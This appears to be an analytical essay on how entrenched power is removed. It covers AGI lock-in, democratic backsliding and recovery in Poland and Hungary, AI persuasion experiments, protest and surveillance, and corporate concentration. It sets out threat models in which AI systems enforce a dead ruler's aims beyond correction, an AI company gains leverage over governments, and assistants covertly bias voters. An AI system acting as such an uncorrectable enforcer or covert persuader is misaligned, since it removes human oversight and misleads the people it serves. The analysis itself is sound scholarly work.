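Rulers have little control over what happens after they die. Near the end of his life, Lenin dictated a letter urging the Communist Party to remove Stalin as its general secretary. After Lenin died, the party's leaders kept the letter from the public and left Stalin in his post.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a person can at least as well and as cheaply, could change this. They claim that an institution run by such systems could feasibly pursue almost any aims for millions of years, but they don't claim that this is likely. Their argument has three steps.

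First, the institution has to preserve the aims. A written constitution leaves a lot open to interpretation, but an AI system could study a ruler's views in detail and apply them to situations he never imagined. Its developers could store many copies and correct any errors by majority vote. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong is

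3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 1%, that is about 0.03%. With nine copies, the chance that most are wrong is about one in 80 million. Copies in different places would also survive a fire or an earthquake.

The second step is to make sure the AI systems keep acting on these aims. Even if the aims are stored perfectly, a system that learns from experience may come to interpret them differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could regularly restart its AI systems from a tested version, or put hard questions to a fresh copy that has had no chance to drift. At the extreme, it could stop all technological progress and forbid any line of thought that might change its values.

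Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. The paper assumes that it starts with economic and military dominance over the world, so no foreign state could destroy it. The institution could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building a rival.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third steps solid and are less sure of the second. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, but they can't rule out every possible cause. The second step seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Nobody has run an AI system for even a few decades, so claims about millions of years rest almost entirely on theory. Holden Karnofsky, who finds lock-in plausible, called his own earlier case for it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. The paper by Finnveden and colleagues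 came out later and fills in much of the missing detail.

Lock-in would matter even if it lasted only a few generations. The paper cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The communist parties survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao, but new leaders dropped many of the two men's policies. AI that enforced a dead ruler's wishes would prevent such policy changes, which have been the main effect of rulers dying in office.

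Longer lives for rulers would extend their time in power much more if AI also protected them from rivals. According to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that the paper cites, the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years if nobody aged. But that result depends on other people continuing to overthrow dictators. Suppose that each year a ruler has a 7% chance of losing power to rivals and a 3% chance of dying. He could expect to rule for ten years (1/0.10), or about 14 without the risk of death (1/0.07). If AI cut the risk from rivals to 0.5%, he could expect to rule for about 29 years, or 200 without the risk of death.

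A ruler who wants his aims to outlive him also has a problem with succession. He will probably want to be able to correct the machines while he is alive, but whoever inherits that ability can change his aims. To prevent this, he would have to build machines that nobody could correct after his death, including his heirs and the engineers who maintain them. He would also need to be confident that the machines understood him properly, because no one could fix a mistake later. Some rulers might take that risk, but others would probably rather pass control of the machines to a son.

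## Removing entrenched governments by election

Voters can remove a ruler without help from generals or party insiders, as long as he must face an election he could lose. Some elected leaders use their time in office to make losing less likely. According to Stokes (2026), presidents and prime ministers in more than 20 countries have won free and fair elections over the past quarter-century and then begun to dismantle public institutions. She considers this a greater threat to democracy today than military coups.

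### How elected leaders entrench themselves

Elected leaders usually need a large majority in parliament to seriously weaken democracy. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) compared 22 countries where elected leaders did so with about a dozen where similar politicians governed but did much less damage. The governing party won an absolute majority of seats in 20 of the 22, but in only three of the others. Majorities tended to be even larger where democracy broke down completely.

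A big enough majority can rewrite the constitution and choose the people who enforce it. In Poland, the Law and Justice party (PiS) won power in 2015. It refused to recognise judges the previous government had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws, and gave their seats to its allies. In January 2016 PiS let a minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television, and dozens of journalists and managers soon lost their jobs, as Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr recount in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025).

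Control of the media is the most common method. *Democracy Report 2026*, by Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, and governments in 32 of them were censoring the media. The figures come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which asks thousands of experts to rate the world's political systems.

These methods give the governing party an advantage that a sufficiently popular challenger can overcome. If friendly television and public money add five points to the governing party's margin, a challenger who would win a fair contest by four points will lose, but one who would win by ten will still win unless the government also bans serious rivals or falsifies the count. Hakainde Hichilema won Zambia's presidency in 2021 after his predecessor's government had imprisoned him on a false treason charge. In 2024, voters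 in Botswana removed a party that had governed for nearly sixty years.

### How often democracies recover

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and measures, among other things, whether elections are fair and whether people can speak and organise freely. V-Dem's researchers call a substantial and sustained fall in democracy "autocratization". A U-turn is an episode in which a country becomes more autocratic and then recovers roughly its earlier level of democracy.

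Once a democracy starts to decline, it usually breaks down. *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020) identified 96 such declines in 70 countries between 1900 and 2019, and democracy survived only 19 of them. It was more likely to survive where courts could restrain the government, where people had lived under democracy for longer, and where neighbouring countries were democratic.

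However, breakdown is often temporary. Using data up to 2023, Nord and Lindberg (2025) counted 99 declines that began in democracies. In 46% of them, democracy broke down and then recovered in a U-turn. The reversal came on average within five years of the start of the decline.

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr think this is far too optimistic. They point out that 36 of the 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022 began and ended below 0.5 on the index, their threshold for democracy. A dictatorship that becomes harsher and then milder can therefore count as a U-turn. They are right that the label can mislead, but this doesn't affect the 46% figure, which covers only declines that began in democracies.

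Their stronger objection is that recoveries don't last. They checked whether each country that had returned to democracy went five years without falling more than 0.05 below its new level on the index. About 82% of the recoveries before 1994 passed this test, but nearly 90% of those since then have failed. The only two that passed, Malawi and Mali, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

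The numbers in the accepted manuscript of their article are slightly inconsistent. It lists 21 recoveries after 1994 but gives the two successes as 10.5%, which would be right for 19. It also notes that five of the 21 ended in 2022, too late to assess. Leaving those out gives two successes in 16, or 12.5%. The failure rate is between 87% and 91% on any of these counts, so the errors don't change the conclusion much.

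More importantly, a country that recovered to 0.70 and then slipped to 0.64 would fail the test while remaining a democracy. In an interview that WBAA published as *After backsliding, democracy often comes back weaker and more fragile* (2026), Cheeseman said that nine in ten recoveries "don't actually last", which listeners could easily take to mean something worse than what he and his colleagues measured. It would also help to know how often democracies that never broke down slip by 0.05 in five years. V-Dem counted 12 countries becoming more autocratic in 2005 and 44 in 2025, so some recoveries may have faded because democracy was weakening in many countries.

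The count of recoveries after 1994 may leave out the most successful ones. A note in the manuscript suggests that it covers only U-turns, which V-Dem's researchers separate from J-turns, in which a country ends up substantially more democratic than before the decline.

The two sets of findings are still compatible. Nord and Lindberg found that 42% of declines since 1994 ended in a U-turn after a breakdown. If one in ten of those recoveries stayed at its new level for five years, about 4% of declines led to a breakdown and then a lasting recovery. This is a rough estimate because the two studies don't cover exactly the same cases. Voters and protesters have removed many leaders who damaged democracy, but they have been much less successful at preventing the next government from doing the same.

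V-Dem's latest figures show ten U-turns in progress in 2025. Guatemala had fully recovered, Poland was still below its 2015 level, and Zambia had become an autocracy again under Hichilema. At the end of that year, the world had 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, and 74% of people lived in the autocracies.

All of these scores depend on expert judgement. *Global Challenges to Democracy* summarises an argument by Andrew Little and Anne Meng that experts' standards may drift over time. If experts have become quicker to notice abuses, some of the recent decline could come from stricter scoring. That would cast more doubt on small changes in a score, such as a drop of 0.05, than on events such as the fall of a government or the arrest of its opponents.

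### Why recoveries fade

A new government inherits its predecessor's appointees. In Poland, a coalition led by Donald Tusk defeated PiS in 2023, but the Constitutional Tribunal blocked its attempts to free public broadcasting from party control. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, could veto new laws, and PiS's candidate narrowly won the 2025 election to replace him. Tusk's government could follow the rules and leave these opponents in place, or break the rules to remove them and weaken the rule of law it had promised to restore.

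New leaders may also come to like the powers they inherit. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers, after ten years in which Mahinda Rajapaksa had weakened the courts and persecuted journalists. Three years later, Sirisena dismissed his prime minister and tried to replace him with Rajapaksa. Rajapaksa's brother won the next presidential election.

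Mass protests during an economic crisis drove Mahinda Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya from Sri Lanka's presidency in 2022, and voters chose a president from outside the traditional parties in 2024. According to Nord and colleagues, the country then reached the highest democracy score in its history. So a recovery that fails the five-year test may still be part of a longer recovery.

Kaufman compared countries' 2024 scores on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index with their scores before they declined. The index also covers how far courts and parliament can restrain the government. Of the 12 countries in his table that had removed the leader responsible for the decline, only four had regained their earlier score. The table here shows three of them, along with Poland and the United States.

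| Country | Before the decline | When the leader left | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Ecuador | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Moldova | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Poland | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| United States | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

After about a year under its new government, Poland had regained nearly half of what it had lost, so its score is weak evidence of where it will end up. In the United States, voters removed Donald Trump in 2020 but brought him back four years later. Kaufman notes that American society stayed deeply polarised in between.

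### Hungary in 2026

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and used them to pass a new constitution. Under that constitution, changing many important laws, including those on the courts and elections, requires a two-thirds vote. An opposition party that won an ordinary majority could take office but be unable to undo much of what Fidesz had done.

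Fidesz also rewrote the election law. Since 2014, voters have elected 106 members of parliament in single constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 93 from national party lists. The new law raised the share of constituency seats from about 46% to 53%, according to Wikipedia's *Elections in Hungary*. It also abolished the second round of voting, so opposition parties could no longer compete separately in the first round and then unite behind whichever candidate had done best.

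Even the list seats help the winner. Suppose three candidates in a constituency get 25,000, 18,000 and 5,000 votes. The losing parties can add their 18,000 and 5,000 votes to their national list totals, which is a common way to compensate losers. But the winning party, which already has the seat, also adds the 6,999 votes its candidate didn't need to beat the runner-up.

These rules suited Fidesz because it was the largest party and its opponents were divided. In 2014 it won two-thirds of the seats with less than half of the vote. But the rules favour whichever party comes first, and on 12 April 2026 that was Tisza, a centre-right party that had never contested a national parliamentary election. The 2026 seat numbers are the National Election Office's final figures, as reported in D&T's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026).

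| | Fidesz in 2014 | Tisza in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of list votes | 45% | 53% |
| Constituency seats (of 106) | 96 | 96 |
| List seats (of 93) | 37 | 45 |
| All seats (of 199) | 133 | 141 |

Fidesz kept only 52 seats with 38.6% of the vote, and the far-right party Our Homeland won six. If the three parties had shared all the seats in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have had about 109, Fidesz 79 and Our Homeland 11. Tisza could have governed with 109 seats, but it would have been 24 short of the 133 it needed to change the constitution. The seat bonus that Fidesz had created for itself therefore gave Tisza the two-thirds majority it needed to undo what Fidesz had done.

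Hungary's April 2026 parliamentary election was free but not fair. International observers quoted in OSCE PA's *Hungary’s parliamentary elections* (2026) said that candidates could campaign freely, but that the governing party benefited from government advertising that repeated its campaign messages, the removal of spending limits and extra public funding. ODIHR noted in *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 12 April 2026* (2026) that the rules also restricted debate inside the election commission, where only the president could propose decisions. A large enough lead can overcome such disadvantages. The opposition party Tisza led by more than 14 points, on a record turnout of almost 80%, and Orbán conceded defeat after 16 years in power.

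Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, had been a Fidesz insider who held posts in state companies and was once married to Orbán's justice minister. He broke with the party publicly in early 2024, after a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. His background probably made it easier for conservative voters to leave Fidesz without voting for the left, and Fidesz could not easily present him as part of the old opposition.

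Magyar also solved the coordination problem that the election law had created. In 2022, six opposition parties ran together and won only 57 seats. In 2026, most people who wanted Orbán gone voted for Tisza, and the older parties nearly disappeared from parliament. Magyar Nemzet's *Tisza Party Secures Two-Thirds Majority, Fidesz–KDNP to Continue in Opposition* (2026) reports that the leaders of one of them, the Democratic Coalition, all resigned after the result. But Hungary's economy had been weak for several years, and we can't tell from one election how much of the swing came from Magyar and how much from falling living standards.

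Few people would have called Hungary a promising case before the election. In November 2025, Kaufman contrasted it with Poland, where PiS had been "unable to close the door on a democratic turnover", implying that Hungary's government had succeeded in doing so. Five months later, Hungarians voted that government out. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a government that can't lose an election from one that has not yet faced a popular enough opponent.

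Unlike Tusk's government, Magyar's can amend the constitution and rewrite the laws that need a two-thirds vote. But Fidesz gave many of its appointees long terms, including 12 years for Constitutional Court judges and nine for the chief prosecutor. The new majority could amend the constitution to remove them early, as Fidesz did to the head of the Supreme Court in 2011, but that would confirm that every new majority may choose its own judges. Magyar also has as much power over parliament as Orbán had, and he could keep the election law that gave it to him.

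By December 2026, only eight months had passed since Tisza's victory. V-Dem's published scores stop at the end of 2025, and Hungary cannot pass Bianchi and colleagues' five-year test before 2031.

### AI and what voters know

Hungarian voters had to hear about Tisza and believe that it could govern. Advanced AI could affect both by persuading people directly or by becoming their main source of political information.

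AI systems can already change some people's minds in conversation. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked Americans to talk with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around ten points.

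*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Over a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

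These experiments probably overstate what would happen in a real campaign. The participants were paid and knew they would be discussing politics, which many people avoid. A shift of a few points on a scale also rarely changes a person's vote. Each side can use the same tools, so some of the effects would cancel out.

They would cancel out less if one company or government controlled the assistant that most people used. Such an assistant might influence voters without arguing, by choosing which scandal to mention first or describing one party's plans more warmly. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that secretly favoured one answer tended to argue for that answer and to agree with it in a survey afterwards,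 and most didn't notice the bias. But many people have only mild opinions about social media, and people may be harder to sway about a party they have supported for years.

Even a small bias could decide a close election. If half of all voters used the same assistant and it moved one in fifty of them from one party to the other, 1% of the electorate would switch. The gap between the parties would change by two points, because one side loses what the other gains. PiS's candidate won the Polish presidency in 2025 by less than two points. The assistant would have had to move about one in seven of its users to cancel Tisza's lead in Hungary. On present evidence, biased AI advice seems more likely to strengthen the handicap than to make a government unbeatable.

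AI could also help challengers. If the governing party controls television, an honest assistant from an independent company might be a voter's best source of news. But governments that censor newspapers would presumably try to control AI systems too. A country with several competing assistants would be better protected than one that relied on a single system, even if that system was fair at first.

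### Elections that decide less

Biased advice affects who wins elections. But if a few oligarchs made the main decisions behind an elected government, as Hadshar fears, even a perfectly informed public could vote that government out without changing who was in control.

Elections can already lose some of their importance while voting stays fair. V-Dem's experts rated the 2024 American election as free and fair, but their measure of how far Congress restrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025. Congress passed 49 laws that year, almost all on minor matters, while the president signed 225 executive orders. This power moved to the president, who is also elected and whom voters can still replace or whose term will run out. If power moved to the owners of AI companies, voters could not remove them.

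A company could use AI to gain entrenched power without anyone breaking the law. If a government gradually came to rely on one company's AI for its budgets, tax inspections and military planning, a newly elected government would inherit the system, as Tusk's government in Poland inherited judges appointed under PiS. If nobody else could do the work, the company could threaten to withdraw the system, and ministers might drop any policy the company strongly opposed.

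AI systems would be easier to remove than loyal judges, because a new government could replace a model in weeks, while a judge may stay for a decade. But that depends on whether the state controls the system or has a realistic alternative supplier, and on whether officials understand the work well enough to notice when an AI system is serving someone else. Being able to replace systems quickly would also help a leader who wanted to fill the government with obedient ones.

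V-Dem defines an electoral democracy as one where elected officials hold political power in practice. A country run by its AI suppliers would not meet that definition, however clean its elections were. But experts would have to notice the change before they could lower the country's score. Voters would also find it hard to notice, because a minister who does what a company wants looks much like one who agrees with it.

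Hungarians could remove Orbán because the office he held still controlled the police, the budget and the law. When he lost, those powers passed to his successor on a fixed date. Elections could also transfer AI-enabled power if elected governments kept legal and practical control of the systems they depended on.

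## Mass protest and the state's capacity to suppress it

People can still refuse to cooperate with rulers who can't lose an election or don't hold one. At the start of 1989, East Germany's communist government looked as secure as any in Europe. That autumn, huge crowds protested in the streets, and within weeks the government had collapsed. Its fall surprised the rulers, foreign observers and most of the protesters.

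### Why secure governments fall suddenly

Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) attributes such surprises to people hiding their opinions. Anyone who dislikes a government but thinks the opposition is weak has good reason to keep quiet, or even to support the government in public. Kuran calls this preference falsification. It also misleads the government's opponents, since each of them may feel almost alone. A government can therefore look secure when most people want it gone, and a minor event that makes the opposition look slightly bigger can bring it down.

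According to *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), Kuran drew on a simple model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. In this model, each person has a threshold, the number of other people who must already be protesting before they will join.

In a group of ten people, Anna will protest alone. Ben and Clara will each join only if they see two others protesting, and the next six people need to see three, four, five, six, seven and eight others, respectively. The tenth supports the government and never joins. When Anna goes out, nobody follows her, and the government sees her as a lone eccentric.

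Now suppose that a policeman insults Ben, who becomes angry enough to protest with only one other person. He joins Anna, Clara sees the two of them and joins too, and each arrival brings out the next until nine people are protesting. Nine of the ten had wanted the government gone all along, and the only change was that Ben became slightly more willing to protest.

The theory explains revolutions better than it predicts them, because nobody can observe Ben's threshold in advance. Ben may not know it himself until he sees Anna in the square.

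### How crowds become power

A government can often ignore a hundred thousand protesters if they all go home in the evening. Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, sets out the usual account of what protesters need besides numbers, which comes from the political theorist Gene Sharp. They win by getting some of the people a ruler depends on, such as soldiers, officials and business owners, to stop cooperating.

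Strikes impose costs on people the ruler needs. A factory owner who backs the government loses money every day workers stay home, and may eventually decide that supporting it is not worth the loss. In South Africa, many white business owners turned towards the anti-apartheid movement after waves of strikes and boycotts by black workers and shoppers, along with foreign sanctions.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law one night in December 2024. Trade unions immediately called people to parliament, and by morning they could credibly threaten a general strike. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who measures how often such movements succeed, says in *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (Krugman, 2025) that the unions' response convinced the generals and others around Yoon that his plan would fail. The unions were not the only pressure on him, since parliament had voted within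 hours to end martial law. Parliament later impeached him, with help from some members of his own party.

Soldiers and police matter most when a ruler decides to use force. In Serbia in 2000, police received an order to fire on demonstrators protesting against a stolen election, but pretended not to hear it, according to *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025). The demonstrators had stolen some police radios, so they heard the order, saw that nobody obeyed and knew they had won.

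*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) found that large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success against a government that used violence. Stephan and Chenoweth expected soldiers to defect more readily to peaceful movements, because an unarmed crowd doesn't threaten their lives, but their test found no significant difference. So defections seem to matter a great deal, but peaceful methods may not make them more likely.

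Even very large protests can fail if the security forces have no ties to the protesters. In Chenoweth's original data, no campaign failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Activists turned this into a rule, although Chenoweth cautions against reading it as one. In Bahrain, about 7% of the population mobilised from 2011, and the monarchy survived. Saudi Arabia sent in troops, which Chenoweth thinks was partly to avoid relying on Bahraini forces who might defect. Automated police would have even fewer ties to protesters than foreign soldiers do.

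### How often protest wins

Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. 53% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the data to 2019 and shortened the limit to one year after the campaign's peak. The first three rows of this table cover the 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019.

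| | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 51% | 26% |
| Partly succeeded | 16% | 12% |
| Failed | 33% | 61% |
| Success rate since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

These figures probably exaggerate how often people who try to bring down a government succeed. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged in a footnote that their data can't include movements that the police crushed early on. If researchers recorded 100 campaigns, of which 51 succeeded, but missed another 100 that failed before anyone wrote about them, the true success rate would be about 26%. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) found that the results are highly sensitive to missing cases.

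Small violent rebellions that failed quickly are also missing from the data, because most of the violent campaigns come from lists of wars, and the main list includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Missing cases could therefore bias the comparison between violence and nonviolence in either direction. But both omissions make success look more common than it is, so the data overstate how reliably protest removes entrenched rulers.

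Researchers also disagree about what counts as nonviolent. About 40% of the nonviolent campaigns had a violent fringe, and crowds that throw stones or burn buildings are hard to classify as either violent or nonviolent. *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance* (2021) argues that unarmed violence should be a separate category and that it sometimes helps a campaign succeed.

The dispute sharpened in 2026. In April, Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the book that had made the comparison famous. The same month, Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reported that some of the book's results were wrong in ways that favoured its argument and that others disappeared under modest changes to the statistics. They see no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective,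 though they don't claim that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan replied in August with a working paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, that calls the evidence "surprisingly strong".

Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded far more often than violent ones, but this may simply be because peaceful movements arise where rulers are easier to remove. For the question of whether societies correct entrenched power, the failure rate of nonviolent campaigns matters more than this comparison. Even in the data most favourable to protest, about half of them did not achieve their aim.

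### Why success rates fell

In the 1990s, 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Since 2010 the rate has been roughly half that, although people started more nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s (96) than in any earlier decade. In April 2025, Chenoweth said that success had kept falling and that campaigns for smaller reforms, such as higher wages or racial justice, were failing more often too.

In 2020, Chenoweth attributed the falling success rate of nonviolent campaigns mostly to changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign drew 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers relied more on marches and less on strikes. Social media let them gather a crowd in days without first building an organisation that could plan, negotiate and keep going. It also made organisers easier to monitor. More than half of the campaigns had a violent fringe, up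 from about a third, which gave governments an excuse for harsh policing.

By 2025, Chenoweth put more weight on how rulers had adapted. Armed uprisings had also become less successful, which protesters' overuse of marches can't explain. Governments had studied earlier revolutions and copied each other's methods. They now teach recruits that protesters are foreign agents who will offer them flowers. They also pay their inner circles in advance and split the security services so that one unit's defection doesn't spread to the rest.

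Governments have also become more careful about whom they hurt. Shooting into a peaceful crowd can backfire because it outrages people who had stayed at home. To avoid this, governments can jail a few organisers on charges such as terrorism, or send plainclothes men who can't be linked to the state. Still, according to the Peace Science Digest, 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, compared with 80% between 1900 and 2006, though mass killings became less common.

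Some of the decline may come from better records. Chenoweth notes that the internet has made it easier to learn about events that once went unreported. If researchers now hear of small failed movements that they would have missed in 1985, the recorded success rate will fall even if movements succeed as often as before. Better records are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because well-known movements in Belarus, Hong Kong and Venezuela also failed.

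### A government falls in Bangladesh

In July 2024, students in Bangladesh protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of independence fighters. Security forces killed hundreds of them, and the killings brought out far larger crowds. Army commanders decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India on 5 August, after 15 years in power.

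The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization* lists Bangladesh among the recent successes of pro-democracy activism, and Hasina's fall easily passes Chenoweth's one-year test. But the students did not end up in charge. After an interim government led by the economist Muhammad Yunus, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) won the February 2026 election by a wide margin. The party that student leaders founded won only a few seats, and Hasina's party could not stand. The BNP's leader, Tarique Rahman, became prime minister, an office his mother, Khaleda Zia, had held for about ten years. She and Hasina had led every elected government since 1991.

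Bangladeshis could choose a government more freely than at any election in the previous decade, but power passed from one established political family to the other. An uprising can remove a ruler in weeks, but building a party that can win and govern takes years, so organisations that already exist when the ruler falls have a head start.

Sometimes members of the old regime take power after an uprising. In Romania, a popular uprising began in Timișoara in December 1989. According to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, second- and third-rank Communist officials who had been plotting with retired generals then used it to replace the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. In Tunisia, protesters won a democracy in 2011, but many lost faith in it after years of unemployment and terrorism. When President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021, he met little popular resistance. All three uprisings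 removed a ruler, but a dataset that covers only the first year or two afterward would miss most of what followed.

### What surveillance does to a crowd

The best early evidence on AI and protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023) matched records of local unrest since the early 2010s with government contracts for facial recognition. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest. To check that the unrest caused the purchases, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but shouldn't directly affect what the police buy.

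On days when the weather would normally bring people out to protest, there was less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts also went on to produce more new software, for commercial customers as well as for the state, so unrest helped to pay for better surveillance technology.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. Places that bought facial recognition probably strengthened their policing in other ways at the same time. The records of unrest come from news reports, and a government that is tightening control may also suppress those reports. Most of these protests were local, so we can't infer from the study whether cameras would stop a revolution.

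More recent work describes what governments are doing but doesn't measure how well it works. Cebul points out that the internet helped activists at first because rulers didn't understand it. Rulers have since caught up. In Mexico, Pegasus spyware has been used against activists, journalists and lawmakers, and India shuts down the internet more often than any other country. In Myanmar, the military cut access to stop people organising, restored it so that news of a gruesome killing could spread, and then cut it again. Chenoweth thinks governments use AI mainly to control information, to choose whom to punish and to divide their opponents. But AI can't have started the fall in protest movements' success rates, because the fall began around 2010, before most police forces had AI tools.

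Going back to the ten people shows why surveillance could have a large effect. Part of the reason that people wait for others is safety in numbers. If the police can punish k people in a crowd of n, each protester's risk is k/n, and someone who will accept a risk of r needs a crowd of at least

n = k / r

Suppose the police can punish only one person. Ben, who needs one companion, accepts a one-in-two risk of punishment. Clara accepts one in three, and the most cautious protester accepts one in nine. These risks correspond to the thresholds that produced a crowd of nine.

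If cameras let the police identify and punish two people instead of one, Ben needs a crowd of four, Clara needs six and the next person needs eight, so nobody joins Anna when she goes out.

A crowd that had already formed would break up. With nine people in the square, each faces a 22% risk, which is too high for the five most cautious, so they leave. That raises the risk for the remaining four to 50%, and two more leave. Ben and Anna are now certain to be punished, so Ben goes home. The police could also read everyone's messages, work out that Anna always goes first and arrest her the night before. Then nobody would protest, and there would be no shooting or mass arrest to anger anyone. Cebul similarly argues that preventive repression stops the large protests that might have led soldiers to defect.

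Real crowds are less delicate than this because thousands of people may share each threshold, so arresting one Anna leaves many others. Punishing two people out of nine is also a very high rate, and no government could easily jail 22,000 people from a crowd of 100,000. But it wouldn't have to jail them, or act on the day. Once software had identified people by their faces, officials could take away their jobs, university places or permission to travel over the following months. A crowd protects people much less from officials who have a record of who was there than from police who can only grab whoever is nearest.

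Surveillance could also make people angrier and so more willing to take risks. In the example, though, if the police could punish twice as many people, Ben would have to become willing to protest when punishment was certain in order to join at the same point as before.

### What AI could do for protesters

Chenoweth argues that activists shouldn't leave AI to governments and technology companies. A small movement could use it to map which businesses and officials a ruler depends on, draft legal petitions, spot signs of infiltration, or rehearse a plan before anyone takes a risk. AI could also free volunteers from writing posts and leaflets.

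AI can already help people document abuses. During Russian local elections in 2018, a group trained software on footage from polling-station cameras to recognise the normal movement of someone casting a ballot. The software flagged unusual movements in far more footage than people could have watched themselves, and the group found hundreds of cases of people stuffing ballot boxes with already marked ballots. But the evidence did not threaten Vladimir Putin's hold on power, because Russia had no independent court or election commission willing to act on it.

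Better communication could matter more, because many protests fail only because people can't coordinate. In the first version of the example, where Ben needs two others, all nine opponents would come out if each knew that the other eight were coming. They stay at home because nobody is willing to be the second to join. A trusted service could collect promises in secret and reveal them only once enough people had signed. This would depend more on good encryption than on AI, although AI might help find willing people or detect false names added by the police.

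| | People come out one at a time | All nine agree to come out together |
|---|---|---|
| Police can punish one person | 1 protester | 9 protesters |
| Police can punish two people | 1 protester | 9 at first, then 1 |

Coordination helps a great deal when people are afraid to protest alone, but much less when they fear what will happen to them even in a crowd. Surveillance adds to the second fear.

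Censorship is a more even contest. AI could help people reword banned messages faster than censors update their filters, but it could also help censors recognise the new wording. A complete internet shutdown makes both uses mostly irrelevant. Shutdowns hurt banks and shops, though, so governments can't keep them up for long without angering people they depend on.

Chenoweth's proposals came out of discussions with activists and technologists, and no one has yet shown that AI tools make movements more likely to succeed. When Krugman compared the contest between movements and governments to an arms race, Chenoweth agreed, "except that the arms are all on one side". Activists could narrow the gap with AI models that they download and run on their own computers, which a government can't easily monitor or switch off. But if a few people controlled the most capable systems, protesters would have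 weaker tools than the people watching them. A general strike would also threaten rulers less if machines already did most of the work.

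## Competition and antitrust against dominant firms

A dominant company usually loses its position when a newcomer makes its product obsolete, as digital camera makers did to Kodak's film, or when the state breaks the company up or restricts what it may do. Voters cannot remove a company's owners, and protests seldom do. If either competition or state action worked reliably and quickly, people would have less reason to worry about a dominant AI company.

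### How long companies last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies whose shares traded in North America between 1950 and 2009. In every sector, the half-life, or the time it took for half the companies to disappear, was about ten years. That is somewhat shorter than the 14 years that the median autocratic regime lasted. A company's risk of disappearing hardly changed as it aged. Methods that included companies still trading in 2009 gave half-lives of ten to twelve years, while counting only companies that had already disappeared gave seven.

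But the study counts a company as dead when it stops reporting sales, and 45% of the deaths were mergers or acquisitions. Bankruptcy and liquidation together made up only 8%. When a big company buys a small one, the study counts a death even though the buyer has become more powerful. The typical listed company also isn't dominant. Companies that were larger when they entered the data lasted longer, and more of them may survive for a very long time than a constant death rate would predict.

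Meanwhile, the largest American corporations have come to own a much greater share of all corporate assets. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) estimated this share from a century of tax statistics in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*.

| | Early 1930s | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 1% of corporations | 70% | 97% |
| Largest 0.1% of corporations | 47% | 88% |

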